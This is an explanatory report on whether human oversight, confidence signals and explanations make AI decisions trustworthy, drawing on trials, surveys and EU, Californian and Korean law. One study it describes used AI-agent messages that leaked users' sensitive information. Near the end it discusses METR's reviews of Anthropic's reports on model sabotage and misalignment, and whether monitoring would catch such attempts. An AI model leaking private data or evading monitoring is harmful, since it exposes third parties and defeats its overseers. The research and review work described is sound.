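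Working out whether they were right is difficult, because if a judge demands cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. The researchers got round this by using the randomisation. Let $U$ be the share of people who faced cash bail although they would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, and $R$ the share who received a signature bond and caused none. Together they make up everyone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, and that total should be the same in both groups. With 1 for the group where the judge saw the score and 0 for the other,

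$$U_1 - U_0 = R_0 - R_1$$

The researchers can observe the outcomes on the right side. If 60% of people are released and cause no trouble when the judges don't see the score, and 58% when they do, the score must have added two percentage points of unnecessary cash bail.

The researchers found that seeing the score did not significantly affect judges' accuracy. But the score alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly by recommending more unnecessary cash bail. When the outcome measured was new crime, the judges' own decisions were preferable if an unnecessary demand for cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the researchers could not tell which was better. In the longer 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which also covers missed court dates and violent crime, the score alone was not clearly preferable at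 any weighting they tried.

Human decisions therefore protected some people from an overly harsh system, which suggests that overseers can be useful. Yet the judges did about as well without the score, so the county could have had the same protection by not using it. The researchers also found no sign that judges were particularly good at overriding the score correctly. Judges may do better than the score because they have other information. Imai (2024), a co-author, notes that they may know things about an arrested person that the score leaves out. The published results cover interim data from one county.

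Green cites evidence that judges elsewhere, in several US jurisdictions, used their discretion differently. They often overrode recommendations to release people, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude from a review of the research that AI tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If judges largely ignore a tool, its errors do little damage, but the tool and the duty to oversee it also achieve little.

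### Where human review improved results

Recruiters improved the gender fairness of an AI system's choices in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which compared several ways of finding candidates. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, where higher scores are fairer. When recruiters chose whom to contact from those recommendations, the score rose to 0.791. Recruiters who searched by hand without recommendations scored 0.813, and those who searched by hand after working through the recommendations scored highest.

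These recruiters could go beyond the AI's list, whereas participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had to pick one of two people. That may explain why the recruiters reduced the AI's bias and the participants passed it on, although the studies also differ in their systems and measures. The fairness score doesn't measure whether the people contacted were suited to the jobs.

Green himself mentions a favourable case. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a tool that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, and an evaluation found that they were able to override many of its errors. The county had defended the tool by pointing to its workers' discretion, and the evaluation gives that defence some support.

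However, the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If the AI is better alone, adding a typical reviewer makes the results worse.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the way researchers run such studies may be partly to blame. Many experiments don't tell participants the right answer after each case, which would let them learn how accurate they and the AI are. The trivia teams described earlier, who saw their AI systems succeed and fail, became better at choosing between them. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they received no such feedback. The caseworker may never get it either, because an applicant she wrongly refuses may simply go away.

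Another approach gives the reviewer a narrower task. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set holds only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could choose any answer. This method reserves human effort for cases where the system is uncertain, but nobody reviews the answers it acts on alone, including the wrong ones.

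### Users who supervise AI agents

People who use AI agents oversee them too, often with no training and no second reviewer. Zhang, Guo and Li tested how well users protect privacy when an agent writes messages for them. They gave each of 300 American adults one of six scenarios, such as a therapist posting on Facebook about her work or an employee answering his mother's question about his job. Participants wrote their own message, read one by an AI agent, and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or liked both. The researchers had picked agent messages that leaked sensitive information, such as details of a patient's recovery, and did not mention privacy until participants had chosen.

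Nearly half of participants (48.0%) preferred the agent's message to their own draft or thought both were good. Participants' own drafts leaked 15.7% of the information they later rated as harmful to share. This would rise to 38.4% if only those who strictly preferred the agent's message sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both sent it too.

Participants could reject the message, and the leak was visible in it. But most judged the message on other qualities, such as tone or catchy wording. Only 28.3% were in the group that chose their own, less leaky drafts and gave privacy as a reason. Some others chose the safer message for other reasons. Every agent message contained a leak, so the study doesn't measure how often agents leak information, and the models it used are now old. But it does show that reading a message before sending it is a weak safeguard if the user isn't looking for the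 relevant problem.

Frequent approval requests can make overseers less likely to catch errors. Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day, one request in 500 would cause $100 of damage, and careful reading would prevent half of that damage. Reading a request is then worth 10 cents on average. If reading takes 30 seconds and the user values her time at $20 an hour, each request costs her about 17 cents to read, so she has reason to approve everything unread. If the agent asked only about the ten riskiest actions each day, and these included all the harmful ones, reading each request would be worth $1 on average.

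Operator's rule of asking the user about significant actions follows this logic, but someone has to define what is significant. A routine reply to a relative might not qualify, even if it reveals an employer's secrets. A long run of harmless requests also encourages what psychologists call "learned carelessness", in which people pay less attention because inattention has had no bad consequences.

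### Blame without control

When an overseer misses an error, people tend to blame the overseer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

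Green sees this pattern in the case of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The companies that made the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors had more say than the detective over whether the police used it. The officers did have some control, since, as Green concedes, they could have investigated more thoroughly. But punishing them did not address the decision to use such an unreliable system.

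Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for a risk if they have causal power over it, enough knowledge, and self-control. The caseworker lacks the knowledge to catch an error in documents she has no time to read, so she isn't responsible for missing it. The managers who gave her two minutes per file may well be responsible, if they knew that was too little time and could have given her more. If several people meet the conditions, they share the responsibility.

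Organisations have a reason to hold staff responsible for an algorithm's errors. Green describes how Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then answered criticism by calling it only a "second opinion" that staff must review. The agency could then credit the algorithm for good results and blame staff for bad ones.

Holding reviewers accountable can make them more attentive, but it can also discourage them from intervening. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after overriding an output may leave it alone if they doubt they can justify the change. The caseworker's office requires a report for every override but not for approvals, so correcting a wrong refusal takes her ten minutes and invites scrutiny, both of which she can avoid by letting it stand.

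## What happens when the measures are used outside experiments?

In everyday use, people question a chatbot's answers fairly often, but the wording of an answer poorly predicts whether they will. In a small study, an AI system with explanations helped sleep specialists more than one without, particularly when they used it to review work they had already done. Surveys show that people want humans to check AI output, but whether they believe anyone does so is closely tied to how much they trust the organisation.

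### What experiments leave out

Most experiments on the three measures give people one short session with an unfamiliar system. Someone who uses a system for months may learn where it fails, or may stop noticing its confidence scores. They may also have options that experiments rarely offer, such as passing a hard case to a senior colleague. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that conclusions about explanations can change when people have this option. It also cites estimates that only about 5% of evaluations of explanation methods involve real users doing their real work.

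Real stakes give people a reason to check AI output, but some still don't. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, cite *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers submitted court decisions that an AI system had made up. A US federal court sanctioned them in 2023.

Experience can correct a user's trust only if she finds out when the system was wrong. Suppose it states 90% confidence but is right 80% of the time. If she learns the result for $n$ answers, chance alone will typically move the share of right answers she sees by about

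$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}$$

To be reasonably sure that the ten-point gap isn't bad luck, she needs enough results for the gap to be about twice the typical chance error, which takes 64. If she learns the result only one time in ten, she needs about 640 answers. Her feedback may also be one-sided. A loan officer learns which approved borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

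### Nearly half a million replies to chatbots

Biswas and Lin studied how people respond to chatbots when no researcher has set them a task, using two collections of English-language conversations. ShareChat contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to release, and Biswas and Lin used only those from the United States up to July 2025. The two collections provided 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations.

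A language model sorted the users' messages into categories. If a chatbot says that applications close on Friday according to an official notice, a user who asks where the notice says so is checking, one who replies that it says Monday is challenging, and one who moves on is accepting. About a quarter of the messages fit none of these categories, for example because the answer made no checkable claim. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 messages. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of a sample of the model's "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many cases the model missed.

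The researchers then looked for features of the answers that tended to come before each reaction. They adjusted for the topic and purpose of the conversation, the length of the answer, its position in the conversation and the AI model. For each cue, they calculated a relative risk ratio:

$$\text{RRR} = \frac{\Pr(\text{check}\mid\text{cue})\,/\,\Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{cue})}{\Pr(\text{check}\mid\text{no cue})\,/\,\Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{no cue})}$$

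If users check 10 unhedged answers for every 70 they accept, a ratio of 1.10 means they check 11 hedged answers for every 70 they accept.

| Cue in the chatbot's answer | Ratio for checking | Ratio for challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Strong expression of confidence | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Appeal to research, experts or another authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggestion to verify the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
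| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

The ratio of 0.96 is too close to 1 to count as a difference. The ratios for web addresses come from an analysis that adjusted for the AI model in less detail. The ratios for uncertainty are surprisingly small, given how strongly hedges changed people's reliance in the simulated trivia task described earlier. Users may ignore hedges in ordinary conversation, or they may look the answer up elsewhere without telling the chatbot.

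None of these ratios shows that a cue caused the reaction. A chatbot may hedge more on questions where users are already doubtful, or give a web address because the user has just asked for one.

The task mattered more than the wording. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, users checked hedged answers slightly more (1.08) and challenged them less (0.86). When Biswas and Lin tried to predict whether users would accept, check or challenge an answer, using the answer's features gave an AUC of 0.551, where 0.5 is chance. Using the topic, purpose and position in the conversation gave 0.592, which is better but still weak.

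Users scrutinised answers far more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users checked or challenged answers at least 71% of the time. Users challenged an answer 24.6 percentage points more often after challenging the previous one than after accepting it. The difference was still 18.3 points when the researchers shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, so most of the repetition came from differences between conversations, such as the user's habits or the task, and less from the preceding exchange.

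The chatbots often claimed support for their answers without showing it. Biswas and Lin found appeals to authority in 31.9% of the relevant answers but web addresses in only 1.33%. Both figures are uncertain, because a small check suggested that about a third of the detected appeals were false alarms, and the saved conversations may lack links that users saw on screen. Even so, a phrase such as "research shows" takes a chatbot's developer no effort to produce, and a user can't inspect it.

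The transcripts can't show what users believed. Someone who moved on may have trusted the answer, verified it elsewhere or stopped caring. Users who left without replying don't appear in the data. The researchers did not grade the answers, so they can't say whether users questioned the ones that were wrong. If 20 of every 100 answers were wrong, users who questioned 28.7% of answers could have questioned all 20, but would have questioned only about six of them if they chose at random.

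The transcripts also don't record whether users opened links. For *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) surveyed 12,217 people online in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US from 5 June to 15 July 2025. Among those who had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, 33% said they always or often clicked through to the sources, 37% said they sometimes did, and 28% said they rarely or never did. These figures are self-reported, although the researchers consider them broadly in line with web-tracking data.

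People who trusted the search answers were more likely to say they regularly clicked the links (46%) than people who distrusted the answers (20%). If people mainly used links to test answers they doubted, you would expect the opposite. Those who trusted the answers may click to read more, or they may trust the answers because the sources have supported them in the past.

A measure that works in an experiment will do less in practice if people ignore it. Suppose opening a source lets users catch 30 of every 100 errors they would otherwise miss. If they open sources for only a third of the wrong answers, they will catch 10.

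### Sleep specialists and an AI that shows its evidence

Kraft and colleagues tested explanations on professionals doing a task from their own work. Sleep specialists look through overnight recordings for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that show up in brain activity, and count them to help diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. The work is slow, and experts often disagree about what counts as an arousal.

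Eight professionals each scored about twelve hours of recordings. They worked without AI, with a system that only marked likely arousals, or with one that also explained its marks by showing its confidence, the threshold it used and the parts of the signals that had counted towards its answer. When they had AI help, they had it either from the start or as a quality check after scoring the recording themselves.

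The researchers had set the AI's threshold to avoid missing arousals, even at the cost of more false alarms. They used the F2 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of marked events that are real, with recall $R$, the share of real events that the system marks:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

A system with 60% precision and 90% recall scores 0.82, while one with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 0.64. The first leaves the specialist with many false alarms to reject, so an explanation that helps her recognise them would clearly be useful. However, the display showed only the signals that supported an arousal and left out those that counted against it.

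Specialists with AI assistance scored significantly better than those without it, and they agreed with each other more. When they used the AI with explanations as a quality check, their median performance in identifying individual arousals was about 30% better than with unexplained assistance. Both the explanations and the quality check took extra time. Most participants preferred to have help from the start, which was faster, even though checking afterwards gave more accurate counts. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor or no changes.

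Specialists who scored the recording first and consulted the AI afterwards did well, a more encouraging result than those of most experiments with laypeople. In Spillner and colleagues' student-dropout task, for example, answering first made people accept more wrong predictions. The specialists had the recording in front of them and the training to judge the AI's suggestions.

But eight people is a very small sample, and because the explained version combined confidence with explanations, the result can't show which of them helped. The comparison with unaided experts also used the clinical standard the researchers had trained the AI on. Where experts reasonably disagree, a specialist who defers to the AI will move closer to that standard even if her own reading was defensible.

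Other research that Kraft and colleagues cite suggests the benefit varies among professionals. In one study, less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations, while experienced ones had no significant gain. In another, clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway, so a hospital can't judge a tool's influence by asking staff.

A hospital that adds explanations also needs a suitable comparison to measure their effect. Suppose the error rate falls from 8% to 6% in a department that adds explanations, and from 8% to 7% in a similar department that doesn't. One percentage point of the first department's improvement probably came from something else, such as better training, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of the explanations. Assigning cases at random, as in the Wisconsin bail trial, gives a stronger test.

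### What people say they want

In Simon and colleagues' survey, 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 21% with news made mostly by AI with "some human oversight". The share rose to 43% when a journalist did most of the work with some help from AI, and to 62% when a journalist did all of it. People apparently prefer having a human do the work to having one check it.

Many people also doubted the quality of news made by AI under human oversight. Respondents compared news made mostly by AI under human oversight with news made entirely by a journalist. The share who expected the mostly AI-made news to be less trustworthy was 19 percentage points larger than the share who expected it to be more trustworthy. They were judging imagined news, and few had much experience of the disclosures that publishers propose, since only 19% said they saw AI labels on news every day,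 although 77% followed the news daily.

In a December 2025 YouGov survey, 72% of UK adults said they would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. This shows a clear demand for control, but it doesn't show that people would use it well or that having it would change their trust. As the earlier example of an agent with 100 daily requests showed, a user who insists on approving every request may have good reason to stop reading them.

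General attitudes to AI are an even weaker guide to reliance. From 22 to 28 June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The concerned share was 37% in 2021, according to Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, and nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023.

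People can be concerned about AI and still trust its outputs. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that young adults worry about losing jobs to AI, and someone might have that worry because AI works well.

People also keep using AI systems they say they distrust. Laughlin (2026) found in *AI Trust Report 2026* that trust in the AI industry had fallen since October 2025 while reported use kept rising. This may be partly because most consumers trusted themselves to use AI. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported in October 2026 that half of Britons used AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust.

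### Does trust in the organisation matter more?

Simon and colleagues also asked people how often they think editors check AI output for accuracy and quality before publishing it. Across the six countries, 33% answered "always" or "often", ranging from 25% in the UK to 44% in Argentina. The figure was 57% among people who strongly trusted the news in their country and 19% among those who strongly distrusted it. Few readers know what happens in a newsroom, so they probably infer how often editors check from their opinion of the press. Knowing about the checks could also make people trust the news more.

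Simple probability shows why a label may do little for an organisation that people distrust. Suppose an honest organisation reviews half its decisions and labels only those, while a dishonest one labels every decision and reviews none. If a person thinks the organisation is honest with probability $h$, the chance she should give that a labelled decision had a real review is

$$\Pr(\text{reviewed}\mid\text{label}) = \frac{0.5h}{0.5h + (1-h)}$$

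For someone who puts $h$ at 80%, seeing the label raises the estimated chance of a real review from 40% to 67%. For someone who puts it at 20%, the estimate rises only from 10% to 11%, so the label gives someone who already doubts the organisation almost no evidence of a review.

Organisations may be able to change what people believe about human oversight. In Denmark, the share of people who thought editors regularly checked AI output rose by six percentage points between 2024 and 2025, while the average across the six countries hardly changed. Simon and colleagues suggest that Danish publishers' efforts to promote their responsible use of AI may explain the rise. The survey can't confirm this explanation, and it doesn't show whether Danish editors actually checked more.

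YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reported in October 2026 that most Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms, although they thought far worse of tobacco and gambling companies. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей*, describes an August 2026 CNBC poll in which most respondents aged 18 to 34 did not trust nine leading figures in AI to "act responsibly".

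Opinions of a company can also change for reasons unrelated to its product's accuracy. In a US reputation survey that Axios (2026) published in May, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The gap was one point in 2024. Supporters of both parties can use the same ChatGPT, so a difference in its reliability is unlikely to explain the gap. They may reasonably disagree about the company's conduct, but trusting an answer because of party loyalty is unwarranted.

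These surveys did not vary both the organisation and the information on the screen, so they can't show which matters more. The organisation's reputation probably matters most to people who can't check its claims, such as a benefits claimant who reads that an official reviewed her case. Users who regularly see whether a system was right have better evidence than its maker's reputation or its confidence label. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, learning that a single answer was wrong affected trust far more than the confidence label did.

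## What does the law require, and who checks that the signals are true?

A benefits claimant who reads that an official reviewed her case has to trust that claim unless someone with access to the office checks it. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to declare how accurate their systems are, make human oversight possible and explain some decisions to the people affected. Most of these duties start only in December 2027 or later. None of the laws compared here requires a system to state its confidence in each output. For most uses the Act treats as risky, the company that sells a system assesses whether it complies.

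### What the AI Act requires

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The duties below apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

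| Articles | Duty | Start for Annex III uses | Start for Annex I products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 15 | The provider tells the deployer how accurate the system is | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | The deployer appoints competent overseers | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | The deployer tells people that AI makes or assists decisions about them | 2 December 2027 | Does not apply |
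| 86 | The deployer explains a decision to an affected person who asks | 2 August 2026, but possibly without effect until December 2027 | Does not apply |

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 13* requires instructions that state the system's expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could affect it. "When appropriate", the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people. A provider could apparently comply by stating that its model is right in 83% of cases and describing when it does worse. Information that helps deployers interpret outputs is required only "where applicable", so the provider may supply confidence scores but doesn't have to. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, people who learned only the AI's overall accuracy did little better than people who learned nothing about it.

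The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions to declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy. These could include calibration, but the article doesn't mention it. All this information goes to the bank, and neither article gives the loan applicant a right to see it.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* covers much of what Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs. The system must enable her to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. But the article sets no minimum time per case and no minimum share of errors she must catch. The caseworker with two minutes per file might have every power on the list and still miss most errors.

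*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the awareness duty is hard to enforce, and that the Act focuses on providers and so does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer sets the caseworker's workload. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them, but it doesn't limit how many files an overseer may handle.

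The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. An arrest like the one in Detroit could therefore fall under the exception.

### A right to an explanation that may not work yet

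Articles 13 to 15 were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also softened the duty to train staff, so employers must now support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

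The Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. Article 86 was not postponed, and the artificialintelligenceact.eu page on *Article 86* gives the August date. But the right it grants covers only decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027.

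The amended Act doesn't settle whether credit scoring is legally high-risk before December 2027. A bank could argue that no system is high-risk until then, and an applicant could reply that credit scoring is already listed in Annex III. Even if the applicant is right, she may not know to ask, because the bank's duty under the Act to tell her about the AI also starts in December 2027. The software company has until then to give the bank the information it would need to answer her well.

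Some systems will remain outside the rules for longer. If a provider puts a credit model on the market before December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the model's design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling identical copies until then. A bank's customers may therefore have no date by which the duties will protect them. Systems intended for public authorities, such as those used to assess benefits claims, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

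Article 86 entitles a person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not depend on whether a human took part. A patient has no such right if the system that read her mammogram is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

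An explanation could describe the AI's role without showing what drove its output. For example, a bank might write that a model scored the application and that an officer refused it because of the score and the applicant's debts. The applicant still wouldn't know which facts produced the score, so she could hardly challenge it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. The paper is from BEUC, a European consumer organisation that had campaigned for the right to explanation.

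### What the Court of Justice requires of an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision, the person affected can usually demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

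The EU Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The ruling makes it harder for lenders to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign off on each score.

The Court explained what "meaningful information" requires in its Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It might be enough to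 say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation. An explanation that cites income would fail if the model had used the applicant's postcode. The Court's suggestion about different data resembles a counterfactual, which can be true and still leave out an important factor. For example, a model that would have approved the applicant with $5,000 less debt might also have approved her if she had lived in another district.

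### California and South Korea

California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business must tell people before it uses an automated system for these decisions and, on request, explain how the system processed their information to produce its output. People can also opt out, with some exceptions. For example, a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal the decision to a human.

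The California rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee who approves every score without reading it doesn't meet this test. The test is more demanding than "a member of staff reviewed this decision", but the business itself initially decides whether it has met the test.

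South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, such as loan-screening systems, must plan how to explain its results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as technically possible. They must also arrange human oversight and keep records of these measures. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

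| Law | What an affected person can learn | Must the system give its confidence in each output? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| GDPR | The procedure and principles applied to her data, mainly for solely automated decisions | No |
| California's rules | How the system used her information and what came of it | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The result and the main criteria, where technically possible | No |

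Some of these rights may lead a lender to disclose a probability, such as a credit model's estimate that a borrower has a 12% chance of default. But the 12% is a prediction about the borrower and doesn't show how reliable that prediction is.

### Why an empty signal can pay

A developer can display "95% confident" without testing the figure, and an office can print "reviewed by a human" on a letter nobody read. Skipping the work saves money, and readers can't tell from the words whether it was done. Liao and Sundar therefore recommend "expensive" cues, and they also call for regulation of how companies signal that their systems deserve trust.

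Some laws give companies another reason to overstate how much a human contributes. The GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions and California's rules both depend on that contribution. The AI Act gives publishers a similar incentive. Since August 2026, they must disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but the European Commission describes the duty as covering text "without human review or editorial control". Schilke and Reimann found that admitting to AI use lowers trust, so a publisher benefits from being able to say that an editor reviewed the text.

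How often someone would need to check depends on what honesty costs. Suppose a proper review takes $c$ of staff time and the fine for a false label is $F$. Auditors examine a share $q$ of decisions and recognise a sham review with probability $t$. An office that cares only about money will review properly if

$$q \times t \times F > c$$

If a review costs $5 and the fine for a sham is $500, auditors who always recognise a sham would have to examine more than 1% of decisions to make shams unprofitable. If they recognise only one sham in five, they would have to examine more than 5%. Auditors who check only the paperwork will miss many shams, because a glance and a careful reading can leave the same entry in a log.

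Outside checks are rare before a system goes on sale. According to the 2026 regulation, only biometric systems, among the uses listed in Annex III, may currently need an assessment by an outside body. Providers of credit-scoring or hiring systems assess their own compliance.

Public authorities can investigate a system after it is sold. The regulation lets the Commission's AI Office inspect premises, appoint independent auditors, and order companies to explain their systems and provide access to them. The Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to cooperate. But these powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, including a bank's own credit model. Bodies that protect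 fundamental rights can obtain documents through those authorities.

### What an outsider could measure

Auditors could test all three signals directly. For stated confidence, they could draw a random sample of outputs from the system's logs and check how many were right. With 400 outputs given at 90% confidence, the margin of error is about three percentage points. The sample has to come from the task the system performs in use, because a system that is well calibrated on exam questions in English may not be on loan applications in Polish. Auditors also need to know which outputs were right. This is a problem in lending, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. To find out, the bank would have to approve some of these applicants at random.

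Explanations need the kind of faithfulness tests described earlier. Suppose 200 refusal letters each name a change that would have reversed the decision. If the auditor reruns the model with those changes and only 150 decisions are reversed, a quarter of the letters were false. The auditor would also have to look for reasons that the letters leave out. Applicants can't run either test.

To test human oversight, the auditor could plant errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewers correct. Airports test security staff this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. An office would have to withdraw the planted cases before they affected anyone. If reviewers correct 60 of 100 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

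The auditor should also count how often reviewers spoil right decisions. With the symbols from the caseworker example ($e$ for wrong outputs, $d$ for errors corrected and $f$ for right outputs spoiled), the share of wrong decisions after review is

$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and reviewers correct 60% of its errors but spoil 1% of its right outputs, just under 3% of decisions are wrong after review. A claimant learns much more from reading that reviewers cut errors from 5% to about 3% than from reading only that a review took place. The 3% figure is too optimistic if the errors planted to test reviewers are easier to spot than real ones.

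None of the laws described above explicitly requires companies to publish these results. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to monitor how their systems perform after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for their monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The template could include calibration on the deployed task and the share of planted errors that overseers catch. But using the template will be voluntary, and a provider would need the deployer's help to measure either one.

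### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's claims about its own safeguards. Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the 186-page report from August 2026, which covers three kinds of risk. One is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to important systems pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic guards against this partly by monitoring what its models do.

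A company can be right that such a risk is low but wrong about why. Suppose its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, but the company credits its monitoring, which would miss most attempts. Trust in the monitoring is then unwarranted, and a more capable model could be dangerous even if the monitoring and the wording of the report stay the same. An outside reviewer therefore has to check both whether the risk is low and why.

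METR's reviews draw on more than the published reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions. The review examined a claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For a later review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) combined nonpublic material from Anthropic with public sources and its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete. In May, METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of a review of another risk report, explained the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so outside review can also change what a company tells the public.

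These reviews have limits as a model for other companies. Anthropic gave METR the confidential material, but a company with more to hide could refuse. The reviews also concern extreme risks from advanced models, not the share of errors that a human reviewer catches. A bank or benefits office would need a different test, and an authority that could compel it to take part if it didn't volunteer.

### What checking costs

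Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A full account of a fraud detector would help fraudsters avoid it, and a list of weaknesses in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to get round it. But in the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice rejected a general exemption for trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person requesting it may see.

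When checking is confidential, readers have to trust the checker. Readers of METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, can't inspect the nonpublic evidence behind it, so they have to rely on METR's judgement. Liao and Sundar cite Knowles and Richards, who argue that documents open to audit can support public trust by letting someone exercise control. Most people will never read an audit, but they can benefit from knowing that an independent body can examine the records and punish false statements.

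The expense is hardest for small organisations to bear. If grading an output takes an expert 20 minutes at $50 an hour, a sample of 400 costs about $6,700. That is roughly 7 cents per application for a lender that handles 100,000 a year, but more than $3 for one that handles 2,000. The small lender could use a smaller sample and accept a wider margin of error, or several lenders using the same model could share the cost if their applicants are similar. The test for overseers is harder to share, because each office has its own staff and workload.

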